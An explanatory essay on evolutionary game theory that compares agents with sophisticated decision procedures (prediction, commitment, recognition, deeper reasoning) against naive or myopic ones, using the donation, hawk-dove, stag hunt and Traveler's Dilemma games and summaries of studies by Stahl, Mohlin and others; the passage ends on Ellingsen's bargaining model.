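# How agents with more sophisticated decision procedures fare against naive or myopic ones

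## Games, decision procedures and how success is measured

A decision procedure is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it knows. Some procedures are simple, such as always cooperating or taking whatever action brings the most immediate benefit. Others involve forecasting what a partner will do, committing to an action in advance, or working out how a choice now will change the partner's later behaviour. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied what happens when agents of both kinds share a population, mostly using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Agents with more elaborate procedures often do better, but simple agents sometimes outperform them, and which does better can depend on how success is measured.

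The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats David Hume's example of two neighbouring farmers as an early version of the problem. One farmer's corn is ripe today, the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and each needs help with the harvest. Neither expects the other to return a favour, so neither helps, and both lose their crops "for want of mutual confidence and security". Suppose that a day's help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 3. One farmer, Ann, can make a promise and keep it even when breaking it would give her a higher payoff, while the other, Ben, always chooses the highest immediate payoff.

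If Ben's corn ripens first and Ann helps him, expecting him to repay her, he gains 3 that day and has nothing to gain by helping her in return, so she ends at −1. If she foresees this, she doesn't help, and both get 0. If Ann's corn ripens first, she can promise to help tomorrow in return for help today. She would keep her promise, and Ben would finish 2 ahead by accepting it, but he considers only the 1 he would lose today and refuses. Ann's ability to keep a promise therefore earns her nothing with Ben, whereas two farmers like her would earn 2 each. Ann and a purely selfish neighbour who looked one day ahead would also earn 2 each, provided that her corn ripened first.

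### The basic games

If the farmers had to choose at the same time, they would be playing the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates, giving up 1 so that the other gets 3, or defects and gives up nothing.

The hawk-dove game, also called chicken, is a contest over a prize, here worth 4. A hawk claims the whole prize. A dove yields to a hawk and splits the prize with another dove. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury that lowers its payoff by 6, so each has an expected payoff of (4 − 6)/2 = −1.

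| Your payoff when | Donation game (gentle = cooperate, harsh = defect) | Hawk-dove game (gentle = dove, harsh = hawk) |
|---|---|---|
| both are gentle | 2 | 2 |
| you are harsh, the other gentle | 3 | 4 |
| you are gentle, the other harsh | −1 | 0 |
| both are harsh | 0 | −1 |

A best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the others do. In the donation game, defecting is the best response to either action, because its payoff is 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation, or that cooperation is a dominated action. The hawk-dove game has no dominated action, because claiming is best against a dove and yielding is best against a hawk.

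A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing alone. The donation game has only one, mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* explains that hawk-dove games have three. In two, one player claims while the other yields, and in the third, both choose at random. With the payoffs above, each player in the random equilibrium claims two times in three, and claiming and yielding both earn 2/3 on average.

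In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, so each hunter has to decide whether to trust the other to hunt stag.

### Four kinds of sophistication

Several different abilities go by the name of sophistication, and an agent can have any one of them without the rest.

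Prediction means forecasting the other player's move before choosing one's own. Its value depends on the game. In hawk-dove, a player who forecasts correctly can claim when the other will yield and yield when the other will claim. In a single round of the donation game, a forecast is useless because defection gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does.

A player is committed, as Ann was, when their future action is bound in a way that others can see and that holds even when they would gain by breaking it. Announcing an intention is not enough, since nobody has a reason to expect a player to carry it out when they would do better by ignoring it. The philosopher Peter Danielson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, avoided this problem by considering how agents are designed. On his view, a conditional strategy is a program that makes a player the kind of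 player it is, and players whose workings are visible do better if they can fix such a program irrevocably than if they decide afresh each time.

Recognition means telling what kind of agent one faces and treating one's own kind differently. Adami and Hintze (2012) describe two ways to do this in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*: read a visible tag, which impostors can copy, or make test moves and watch how the opponent replies. Some philosophers add an argument from similarity that requires no observation. If the other player is an exact replica of me and will do whatever I do, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and mutual cooperation is better. Their opponents answer that my choice does not cause the replica's choice, and that defecting still gives me a payoff 1 higher whatever the replica does.

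Shaping means acting so as to change what a learning opponent learns to do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found a form of shaping that they called extortion. Whenever the opponent changes its play in a way that raises its own payoff, the extortioner's payoff rises by more. An opponent that keeps improving its own payoff therefore ends up cooperating, but gets less than the extortioner.

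Simple agents lack these abilities in different ways. A naive fixed rule such as "always cooperate" ignores both the payoffs and the partner. A best-responder picks the action with the highest payoff given what it expects others to do. A myopic agent is a best-responder that counts only the present round. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, names two things that the agents in most evolutionary models fail to understand. Like Ben, they do not see that their own behaviour may affect how opponents play in future. They also overlook the possibility that opponents are adjusting their behaviour.

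Even a myopic best responder has to know which actions are available, what payoff each one gives, and how the rest of the population is behaving. An imitator needs much less information, only what has worked and not why. Mailath also points out that this kind of naivety is more plausible in a large population. One trader among thousands hardly moves the market, so she loses little by ignoring her influence on it. In a small group, ignoring that influence is harder to justify, and an agent who takes it into account has more to gain.

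### How types spread

The replicator dynamics describe how a mix of types changes over time. Write x for a type's share of the population, f for its average payoff, and F for the average payoff of the whole population. Then

dx/dt = x(f − F).

A type that earns more than the average grows in proportion to the gap, and a type that earns less shrinks. In biology this happens because successful organisms leave more offspring, but among people copying is enough. The economist Karl Schlag showed that the same equation follows if each person compares results with someone picked at random and, if the other did better, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference. John Nash suggested something similar in his 1950 thesis. In his second interpretation of equilibrium, the participants need no complex reasoning and simply learn from experience which strategies do well.

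In a large population playing the donation game, half the players cooperate and half defect, and partners meet at random. A cooperator earns 2 half the time and −1 half the time, an average of 0.5. A defector earns 3 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 1.5. The population average is 1, so the cooperators' share changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25.

To calculate each type's share in the next generation, one gives every agent a base fitness before it plays, then multiplies the type's current share by its total fitness divided by the average. With a base fitness of 2, cooperators have 2.5 against an average of 3, so their share falls from 50% to 41.7%, and then to about 33% in the following generation. A larger base fitness would slow the decline but not reverse it, because a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same population. This result depends heavily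 on agents meeting at random. Martin Nowak and Robert May found that when agents play only their neighbours on a grid, cooperators can survive alongside defectors for some values of the payoffs.

The decline of cooperators is an instance of a general theorem that the replicator dynamics eliminate all strictly dominated strategies in the long run if every strategy is present at the start. Such strategies can survive, however, among learners who are a little cleverer than imitators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a result by Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm about people who compare their current strategy with every alternative and switch only to ones that are now doing better. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that is identical to paper but always scores slightly less, such a population can cycle forever with a sizeable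 share of its members playing the inferior copy.

### Three scores that can disagree

One can judge an agent by whether it outscores its opponent in a match, by its average payoff across a given population, or by whether its share of the population grows. Writers on this subject have sometimes shifted from one measure to another, causing considerable confusion.

In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament of 204 strategies, which shows that a strategy can win most of its matches and still have a low average score. "Always defect" won 93% of its matches but came 203rd by average score, with 1.81 points a turn. Tit-for-tat, made famous by Robert Axelrod's tournaments, starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. It won no matches but came 69th, with 2.64 points a turn.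 The top scorer, a strategy trained by computer to maximise its points, won 23% of its matches and averaged 2.94.

An agent that always defects can never score less than its opponent. But it can win with a low score, because a win only requires the opponent to score lower, and most of its wins came in matches where both sides were stuck defecting. When Knight and colleagues then ran the replicator dynamics from equal starting shares, only strategies that ranked near the top by score survived.

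In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched volunteers with either an extortioner or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every human they played but earned less than the generous partners did, because the volunteers refused to cooperate fully with them, even though refusing also cost the volunteers money.

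A type can also spread while its average payoff falls. In the donation game above, the defectors' share rises from 50% to 58% in one generation while their average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.25. They keep spreading until they are nearly the whole population and earn almost nothing. This happens because a type grows whenever it earns more than the population average, even if its growth lowers that average. A high score may also depend on exploiting victims who will soon disappear.

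The clearest case of an agent that wins every match and still dies out comes from Adami and Hintze. They used the standard tournament payoffs, in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The winning strategy, a relative of the extortioner, holds its opponent's long-run average at exactly 2 whatever the opponent does. Against Pavlov, which repeats its last move if that went well and switches if it went badly, the winner averages about 2.45 and Pavlov gets 2.

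But each strategy also plays against copies of itself. Two Pavlov players settle into cooperation and earn 3 each, while two winners earn only 2 each. In an evenly split population with random meetings, the winner therefore averages about 2.23 and Pavlov 2.5. Even when winners make up nine-tenths of the population, they average 2.05 against Pavlov's 2.1. Pavlov's share of the population grows from any mixed starting point, and simulations with 1,024 agents gave the same result as the equations.

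### Evolutionary stability and invasion

To invade is to grow from a very small share in a population made up of other types. The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade it. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to A when it plays B. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B, one of these holds:

- E(A, A) > E(B, A), so that the newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
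- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B), so that the newcomer keeps pace against residents but does worse when newcomers meet.

Defection in the donation game meets the first condition, since a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 while they earn 0. The match-winning strategy of Adami and Hintze fails the second. A rare Pavlov player earns 2 against it, the same as residents earn against each other, so the first condition is a tie. But two Pavlov players earn 3 against each other, while a resident earns only 2.45 against a Pavlov player, so Pavlov invades.

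Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, and stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the hawk-dove game, the stable population is two-thirds hawks. If hawks rise to 80%, they average 0 while doves average 0.4, so the share of doves grows. If hawks fall to half, they average 1.5 while doves average 1, so the share of hawks grows. In the stable population everyone averages 2/3, a third of what they would earn if all were doves.

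Some types cannot invade when rare but take over once they are common enough. Adami and Hintze gave their match-winner a tag that lets it recognise its own kind and cooperate with them. Against a population that always defects, the tagged version earns 3 from its own kind and 0.75 from defectors, who earn 2 from it and 1 from each other. It therefore dwindles if it starts below a fifth of the population, but drives the defectors out if it starts above that.

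The test for stability also assumes that the population is disturbed once and then left to settle. Real populations keep producing new variants, which can overturn a result between two fixed types. Without the tag, the same match-winner narrowly beats one forgiving strategy in the evolutionary sense, earning 2.125 against that strategy, which earns 2.11 against itself. But when Adami and Hintze started with a population of only match-winners and allowed mutation, it evolved into the forgiving strategy over about 500 generations. A match-winner can fix its opponent's score only if four probabilities satisfy an exact relation, and almost any mutation breaks that relation.

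## Predicting opponents whose type is hidden

An agent that meets strangers cannot tell how each one reasons, but it can still predict what they are likely to do. It might assume that they act at random, that they expect others to act at random and respond accordingly, or that they reason one step further. The number of such steps is an agent's depth of reasoning. In most models that test whether deeper reasoners earn more and spread, they do so only in certain games.

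### Smart players and lucky ones

In *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1991), the economist Dale Stahl asked whether evolution would produce the extremely intelligent players that game theory usually assumes. In his model, published in final form in 1993, each dumb player always takes one fixed action. Smart-1 players know the payoffs and how many dumb players take each action, and they choose a best response to some forecast that fits those facts. Smart-2 players also know what the smart-1 players will do, smart-3 players also know what the smart-2 players will do, and so on. If several actions qualify, a player chooses among them by an inborn order of preference. Each type then grows or shrinks according to its payoff.

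Stahl proved that in games with a single rationalisable action, dumb players who happen to hold that action persist beside smart players of every level, while all other dumb players die out. To find the rationalisable actions, one deletes every action that is not a best response to any forecast of the opponents' play, then repeats this in the smaller game that remains until there is nothing left to delete. In the donation game, only defection survives this process.

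Suppose a population playing the donation game starts with 40% dumb cooperators, 30% dumb defectors, 20% smart-1 players and 10% smart-2 players. Everyone except the dumb cooperators defects, so the other three groups earn the same payoffs and grow at the same rate. They keep their 3:2:1 ratio as the cooperators disappear, and the population ends with 50% dumb defectors, 33% smart-1 players and 17% smart-2 players. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart", since payoffs depend on what players do and not on how they decide.

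Where the deletion takes several rounds, smart players gain a head start by dropping bad actions sooner. But after a finite time they all take the same action as the lucky dumb players, and the proportions stop changing. Stahl also showed that in any game where the overall mix of actions settles down, no level dies out. Even where play never settles, dumb players cannot disappear for good as long as smartness has an upper limit. If they were dwindling to nothing, each kind of smart player would eventually stick to one action, and the dumb players who always take that action would do just as well. Smart players at every level would therefore dwindle too, which is impossible because the shares must add up to 100%.

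Stahl argued that a dumb player could inherit a separate fixed action for each game. He was answering the objection that a fixed action suits only one game, while a smart player can cope with many. With ten games of two actions each, 1,024 dumb types cover every combination, and one of them is right in every game. His argument requires a finite list of games and a population that contains that type from the start.

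### Replying to the levels below

Two later models come from experiments on how people play unfamiliar games. In both, type 0 chooses each action with equal probability, and type 1 plays a best response to type 0. The models differ from type 2 upwards. In the level-k model, type k acts as if everyone else were type k − 1. In the cognitive hierarchy model, type k believes that everyone else belongs to some lower type, knows the relative proportions of those types, and responds to the mix. Players in both models don't allow for others who reason as deeply as they do. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), reports that such models often predict people's first attempts at a game better than equilibrium does.

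Most people in these experiments seem to be type 1 or 2, and type 3 or above is very rare. *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) uses the replicator dynamics on the cognitive hierarchy types to study why evolution might not have taken most people beyond type 2, and finds that the answer depends on the game.

In the stag hunt, a coordination game, a player facing a random opponent expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so type 1 hunts hare. Type 2 expects a mix of random players and hare hunters, which makes hare even more attractive, and every higher type also hunts hare. Type 0 earns less than the rest and dies out. The other types all earn the same and keep their starting proportions. Their extra reasoning doesn't lead them to hunt stag together, which would be better for them.

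Deeper reasoning can even prevent two players from coordinating. Suppose Ann is hunting stag, Ben is hunting hare, and each reconsiders from time to time. If each expects the other to repeat their last choice, whoever reconsiders first will switch, and they will match. If each expects the other to switch, both stay as they are and the mismatch continues. Nax and Newton (2022), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, use a similar case to show that depth of reasoning matters in the short run. They then prove that it stops mattering in the long run if players occasionally make mistakes, and make them less often when they would lose more by them. A population of any depth then spends most of its time at the outcome that is safer against an unpredictable partner, which in this stag hunt is hare.

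**Hawk-dove.** Against a random opponent, claiming earns 1.5 and yielding earns 1, so type 1 claims. Type 2 yields if there are more than half as many type 1 players as type 0 players, and otherwise claims. Mohlin proved that from any starting mix containing every type, the population moves to a state where overall play matches the game's evolutionarily stable mix. With the payoffs used here, that means two-thirds of all choices are hawk. The two actions then pay

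- claiming: 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 4 = 2/3
- yielding: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2 = 2/3.

A type 0 player, who does each half the time, also averages 2/3, and so does every other type. Since all types earn the same, selection stops, and it can stop at very different mixes of types. A population that starts with 90% type 0 and 5% each of types 1 and 2 stops changing when type 0 has fallen to two-thirds. One that starts with a third type 0, half type 1 and a sixth type 2 doesn't change at all.

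However, no single type can take over the whole population. If everyone were type 1, everyone would claim and earn −1, and a type 2 player who yielded would earn 0 and spread. If nearly everyone were type 2 and the rest were type 0, the type 2 players would expect random opponents, because they assume that no opponent is type 2. They would claim and earn about −1, while the type 0 players, who choose at random, would earn about −0.5.

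Deeper reasoning does help in the **Traveler's Dilemma**. Two players each name a whole number from 0 to 200. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. If not, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. The best response to any known number above 0 is therefore one lower, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 0. Against a random opponent the best choice is 196, so type 1 names 196, type 2 names 196 or 195, and type k never names a number below 197 − k.

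The deepest type present always makes the most profitable choice of any type, or ties for it, so its share grows. Mohlin proved that only types deep enough to reach the equilibrium survive, which takes 197 steps with these numbers. If no type is that deep, the deepest one present takes over. The population earns less as deeper types spread, because players get 196 each if they all name 196 but nothing if they all name 0.

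Always playing the equilibrium choice of 0 doesn't work either. A player who did this among type 5 players would get 2, while the type 5 players name 192 or more and earn at least 192 from one another. Populations of equilibrium players and type 5 players can therefore each resist invasion by the other.

Not every game that repeated deletion reduces to one action rewards depth in this way. Mohlin gives the following example, with payoffs to the player choosing the row:

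| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A mixture of B and C earns more on average than A whatever the opponent plays, and once A is ruled out, C always earns more than B, so only C is rationalisable. But type 1 expects a random opponent, so it plays B for the chance of earning 8. Two B players earn nothing from each other, while a random player earns 5/3 on average against a B player. The population settles at 15/19 (79%) random players, with the rest playing B. Everyone earns about 2.1, compared with 1 if they all played C.

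The apparent contradiction with Stahl's result arises because his population would have included dumb players who always choose C. Such a player would earn about 2.5 in this population and become more common. Without one, selection can only make the random type as a whole more or less common, and cannot favor just the third of its choices that are C. Mohlin found that a type that correctly forecasts the whole population, including itself, also removes the anomaly, because play then converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

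The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin 2012), uses the level-k model instead, and lower types again coexist with higher ones. If deeper players can see how shallow their partners are, shallow types can survive even in the Traveler's Dilemma, because their predictable behaviour works like a commitment.

### Longer interactions

Competition and coordination also favor different types when players meet repeatedly and learn about each other. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) simulated five types of player, from one that only tracked how often its opponent made each choice (type 0) to one with four layers of reasoning about the opponent's beliefs (type 4). In a hide-and-seek game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, type 4 took over the whole population. Its advantage over the shallowest types was smaller than its advantage over those just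 below it, because a deep reasoner has more possibilities to rule out before it can exploit anyone. In a game where both players gained by coordinating, types 1 and 2 ended up sharing the population, and type 1 players with deeper partners scored highest.

Players can also do better by reasoning less deeply. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a pot or pass and let it grow. In the version that Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) studied in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, the pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass, and the player who takes it gets 80%. A first player who reasons back from the last turn will take at once, getting 0.4 and leaving 0.1 for the other. If both passed until the second player took the pot on the fourth turn, the first would get 0.8 and the second 3.2.

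Lenaerts and colleagues had different types of player compete, each combining a starting belief about when others would take with zero to four steps of reasoning. Types with limited reasoning flourished, provided they sometimes made errors and waiting promised larger gains, and optimistic beliefs about others spread with them. Play typically ended about halfway, as it does in experiments with people. The researchers chose the error rate and the strength of selection to fit those experiments, so this match is weaker evidence than the survival of shallow reasoners across a wide range of settings. A follow-up, *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025), had biased and unbiased level-k reasoners compete and again found that optimism was an advantage.

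### When new games keep arriving

Stahl's lucky players need a finite list of games, a limit that Robalino and Robson (2014) removed in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*. In the simplest version of their model, one player goes left or right, and a second player then picks one of the two outcomes on that side. Each round uses four outcomes drawn at random from a pool to which new ones keep being added. Players know what each outcome is worth to themselves but not to others, so the first mover has to predict what the second will pick.

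Naive players treat each combination of outcomes as a separate problem, and in a new one they can rely only on their own payoffs. Sophisticated players watch what second movers choose and remember which outcome in each pair those movers prefer. This gives them far less to learn, because ten outcomes make 10,000 possible games but only 45 pairs. An eleventh outcome adds 4,641 games but only 10 pairs.

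When new outcomes arrive at a moderate rate, sophisticated players come to know almost all of their opponents' preferences, while naive players still face almost nothing but new games. No fixed rule for playing new games can avoid mistakes. Suppose going left leads to either the first mover's best outcome or their worst, and going right leads to one of the two middling ones. Going left is correct only if the second mover prefers the first mover's best outcome to their worst, which happens half the time if the players' payoffs are unrelated. Robalino and Robson proved that sophisticated players who make the best use of what they have learned eventually take over in every role that involves prediction.

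If about n^α rounds pass before a new outcome joins a pool of n, the result holds in this two-choice game for α between 1 and 3. When α is below 1, outcomes arrive too quickly for even the sophisticated players to keep up. The naive players have time to learn each game separately when α is above 3, and may do just as well.

The disagreement with Stahl is therefore about whether the population can contain a player who is right by luck. For any series of games, some fixed rule would have guessed correctly throughout, but nobody could have known which rule to include without knowing the series in advance. The model conflicts less with Mohlin, because sophistication here means learning what other people want, which doesn't require reasoning one step further than a rival. The model also relies on large populations, in which no second mover gains by disguising their preferences. In a small group,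 some second movers might gain by doing so, and a sophisticated first mover could be misled about what they want.

Simulations suggest that variety matters. In the tournaments of *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, strategies such as tit-for-tat did badly when the game kept changing, while agents that inferred others' beliefs and desires had a clear advantage. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) reports a similar advantage for such agents over fixed strategies in settings where agents choose whether to cooperate.

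### The cost of thinking

The results so far assume that reasoning uses no resources. Stahl noted that if each level of reasoning takes more resources to maintain than the one below, and the resources needed eventually outweigh anything a player could gain, there is a limit to how smart a surviving player can be. Mohlin left these demands out of his calculations but pointed out that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest.

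When all types earn the same, even a small penalty for reasoning determines the final mix of types. If each step of reasoning in the hawk-dove game with types 0, 1 and 2 lowers a player's payoff by 0.05 per round, type 2 dies out and the population settles at about 73% random players and 27% type 1. Type 1 players gain just enough from claiming every time to offset the penalty. Everyone ends up with about 0.78, more than the 2/3 they earned without the penalty, because fewer players claim.

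In Robalino and Robson's model, by contrast, naive players keep making mistakes however long they play, so sophisticated players still take over if the extra burden of sophistication is small enough. They might even need less memory, since they store preferences between pairs of outcomes instead of a separate answer for every game.

### Whether depth is a lasting trait

Selection can favour deep reasoners only if a player's depth of reasoning is reasonably stable, and Mohlin's model assumes that players have the same type in every game. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) tested this assumption by having 116 students play ten games without learning the results as they went.

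Four were undercutting games. In one of them, players chose a number from 1 to 7 and won $10 by choosing exactly one less than an opponent who chose 4 or less, or by choosing 4 against an opponent who chose a higher number. A level 1 player chooses 4, level 2 chooses 3, level 3 chooses 2, and higher levels choose 1. The other six were guessing games, in which each player had a range of permitted numbers and a multiplier, and earned more the closer their guess was to their multiplier times the other player's guess.

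| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 58% | 26% |
| Two guessing games | 35% | 31% |
| Undercutting games as a group and guessing games as a group | 27% | 29% |

Students' depth of reasoning was therefore fairly stable within one family of games and barely stable within the other, and depth in one family did not predict depth in the other. Ranking the students instead of comparing their exact levels did not improve the prediction. If Ann reasoned more deeply than Ben in the undercutting games, Ben was slightly more likely than Ann to be the deeper reasoner in the guessing games.

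One explanation is that many students weren't reasoning in steps in the guessing games. Only 14% of their guesses exactly matched the prediction for any level above 0. The figure was 49% in an earlier experiment with similar games by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford, but their participants first had to pass a test on working out best responses. Georganas and colleagues suspect that this test and the earlier experiment's longer instructions prompted people to reason in steps.

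The researchers calculated how much each student's choices would earn against those of all the others. Level 2 players did best, ahead of the students who reasoned more deeply, because so many of their opponents were level 1.

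## Rigid players against flexible best-responders

In some games, it is a handicap to be able to see what an opponent is going to do and choose the best reply. An opponent who knows about this ability can commit to a plan and leave the observer to adapt. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of his theory of bargaining on this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that negotiators who visibly give up the freedom to make concessions can force the other side to make them, much as an army that burns the bridge behind it shows that it won't retreat.

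The political scientist Steven Brams pointed out that in chicken, a player known to foresee the other's move loses. Suppose Ann can foresee Ben's move in the hawk-dove game, and Ben knows it. If he decides to claim, she will foresee this and yield, because yielding gives her 0 and fighting gives her −1. If he decides to yield, she will claim. Ben therefore gets 4 by claiming and 0 by yielding, so he claims and Ann gets 0.

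Foresight helps Ann as long as Ben doesn't know she has it. If he claimed two times in three, as in the random equilibrium, she could always do the opposite and average 4/3, twice what she would get without foresight. She loses only when Ben knows that she can foresee his move and will always choose the best reply to it. She could avoid the loss by hiding her ability, or by committing, before Ben chose, to claim.

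### When binding oneself pays

Game theorists call a player who commits first a Stackelberg leader, after an economist who studied firms that set their output before their rivals. The leader's payoff is the most a player can get by fixing a plan in advance when the other player sees it and chooses the best reply. In the hawk-dove game, the leader claims and gets 4, compared with 2/3 in the equilibrium where both players randomize.

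Commitment helps a leader only if it changes the other player's reply. In a single round of the donation game, Ben's best reply is to defect whatever Ann does. Ann gets −1 if she commits to cooperating and 0 if she commits to defecting, so the most she can get as leader is 0, the same as without committing. A promise to cooperate only if Ben does would change his best reply, and Kalai, Kalai and colleagues show in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* how much more such conditional commitments can achieve.

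*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) shows that in other games, players can gain by committing to a dominated action. Suppose Ann can stock her shop with good or poor products, and Ben decides whether to buy without knowing which she has stocked.

| | Ben buys | Ben doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stocks good products** | Ann 2, Ben 1 | Ann −1, Ben 0 |
| **Ann stocks poor products** | Ann 3, Ben −1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

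Ann earns 1 more by stocking poor products than good ones, whatever Ben does, so he expects poor products and doesn't buy, and both get 0. If she visibly commits to stocking good products, he buys, and she gets 2 while he gets 1. She could do even better by committing to a random mix in which slightly more than half of the products are good. Ben would still gain on average by buying, and Ann would average almost 2.5.

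*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in what the second player sees can remove the leader's advantage. Suppose Ben's information about Ann's stock is wrong 1% of the time. If he is certain that she has stocked good products, he will dismiss any report of poor ones as an error and buy anyway. But his certainty would be misplaced, because Ann would then gain by stocking poor products.

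This argument rules out only an equilibrium in which Ann always stocks good products. In another equilibrium, she stocks them 99% of the time, and Ben buys after every good report and after about two-thirds of bad ones. Ann then averages about 1.99, so she keeps nearly all of her advantage. In the hawk-dove game, noise need not hurt Ann, because claiming is already her best action against an opponent who yields.

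### Rigid hawks in a mixed population

Commitment can also come from a player's nature. Suppose a share x of a population consists of rigid hawks, who always claim. The rest are best-responders who can see whom they are facing. They yield to hawks, and when they meet each other they play the random equilibrium, which is worth 2/3. With random meetings, the average payoffs are

- rigid hawks: 4(1 − x) − x = 4 − 5x
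- best-responders: (2/3)(1 − x).

When hawks are rare, they earn almost 4 while best-responders earn about 2/3, so hawks spread. They stop spreading when the two payoffs are equal, at x = 10/13, or about 77% of the population. Everyone then earns 2/13, or about 0.15, less than a quarter of what best-responders would earn without hawks. About 62% of meetings end in a fight, compared with 44% without hawks.

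The hawks do so well because best-responders can identify them. Suppose instead that best-responders know the share of hawks but not which opponents are hawks. As long as hawks make up less than two-thirds of the population, best-responders claim just often enough to bring the overall rate of claiming to two-thirds, and everyone earns 2/3. If hawks exceed two-thirds, best-responders always yield and earn more than the hawks, whose share falls. Best-responders who can identify their opponents therefore end up earning about 0.5 less than those who can't.

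Banerjee and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, studied populations that mix optimisers with players who each have a fixed action. They considered optimisers who know what their opponent will do and optimisers who know only what the population as a whole does. Mohlin cites this work as an example of how players can benefit from limited rationality if others can observe it. The benefit depends on which action is fixed. A rigid dove earns nothing from hawks or from best-responders, who claim the resource as soon as they recognise the dove.

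Players with a fixed action can sometimes survive without being recognised. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992), optimisers who choose the best reply to what the population did in the previous period don't necessarily drive out players who use a dominated strategy.

The final payoffs depend on the assumption about how best-responders treat each other. Stahl objected to assuming that smart players play an equilibrium among themselves, because when a game has several equilibria, the model ought to explain how players coordinate on one. If best-responders could agree to toss a coin over who claims, they would avoid fighting each other and average 2 when they met. Hawks would still invade, because a rare hawk would earn nearly 4. Hawks would now settle at two-thirds of the population, with everyone earning 2/3, so best-responders would again lose most of what they could earn on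 their own.

The outcome also depends on which other types can appear. Banerjee and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, examined earlier examples in which players responded to an opponent's visible type and evolution led them away from Nash equilibrium, and concluded that these examples were not robust. The mix of hawks and best-responders has a similar weakness. A newcomer that looked like a rigid hawk but yielded to real ones would earn 4 from each best-responder and 0 from each hawk. In the stable mix, it would average 12/13, six times what everyone else earns. Rigid players can therefore keep their advantage only if their rigidity is hard to fake.

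### Shallow reasoning as a commitment

A player who reasons only a step or two ahead can be as predictable as one with a fixed action. Mohlin extended his model of reasoning types so that a player who reasons more deeply than the opponent can see the opponent's type and choose the best reply to it. The shallower player cannot see how deeply the opponent reasons. Two players of the same type recognise each other and play an equilibrium.

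In the Traveler's Dilemma with numbers from 0 to 200, the deepest type takes over the population when types are hidden. When deeper players can see their opponents' types, a type 1 player still names 196 against them, and they reply with 195, which earns them 197 and leaves the type 1 player with 193. But two players of the same type both name 0 and earn nothing, so a single type 1 player in a population of deep reasoners would earn 193, while the deep reasoners would earn nothing against each other.

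Mohlin proved that with types 1, 2 and 3, evolution leads to a mix of all three. With the numbers used here, each type settles at about a third of the population and earns about 130 on average. The deepest reasoners have no lasting advantage because they earn nothing from one another. The main differences between hidden and visible types remained when Mohlin tried two other assumptions about what happens when players of the same type meet.

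Fixed behaviour doesn't help in this game if it provokes a damaging reply. When Mohlin added a type that always played the equilibrium choice of 0, players who anticipated this also chose 0, so the type earned nothing and died out.

Mohlin found that in games with a hawk-dove structure, the types above 0 end up with equal shares if there are enough of them. This result relies on two players getting the same payoff when they choose different actions. But in the hawk-dove game used here, the player who claims gets 4 and the one who yields gets 0.

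With these payoffs and only types 0, 1 and 2, the shallow reasoners drive out the deeper ones. A type 1 player expects a random opponent and claims, and a type 2 player sees this and yields. Both types earn the same against type 0, so type 2 always earns less than type 1 overall. The population ends up entirely type 1 and earns 2/3. These players avoid the low payoffs of the rigid hawks because they change their behaviour when they meet each other.

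### Fixed demands and threats

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, modelled bargaining over a prize that can be divided in any proportion. Obstinate agents make demands that don't depend on the opponent, while sophisticated agents adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. If the size of the prize is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the prize is split equally.

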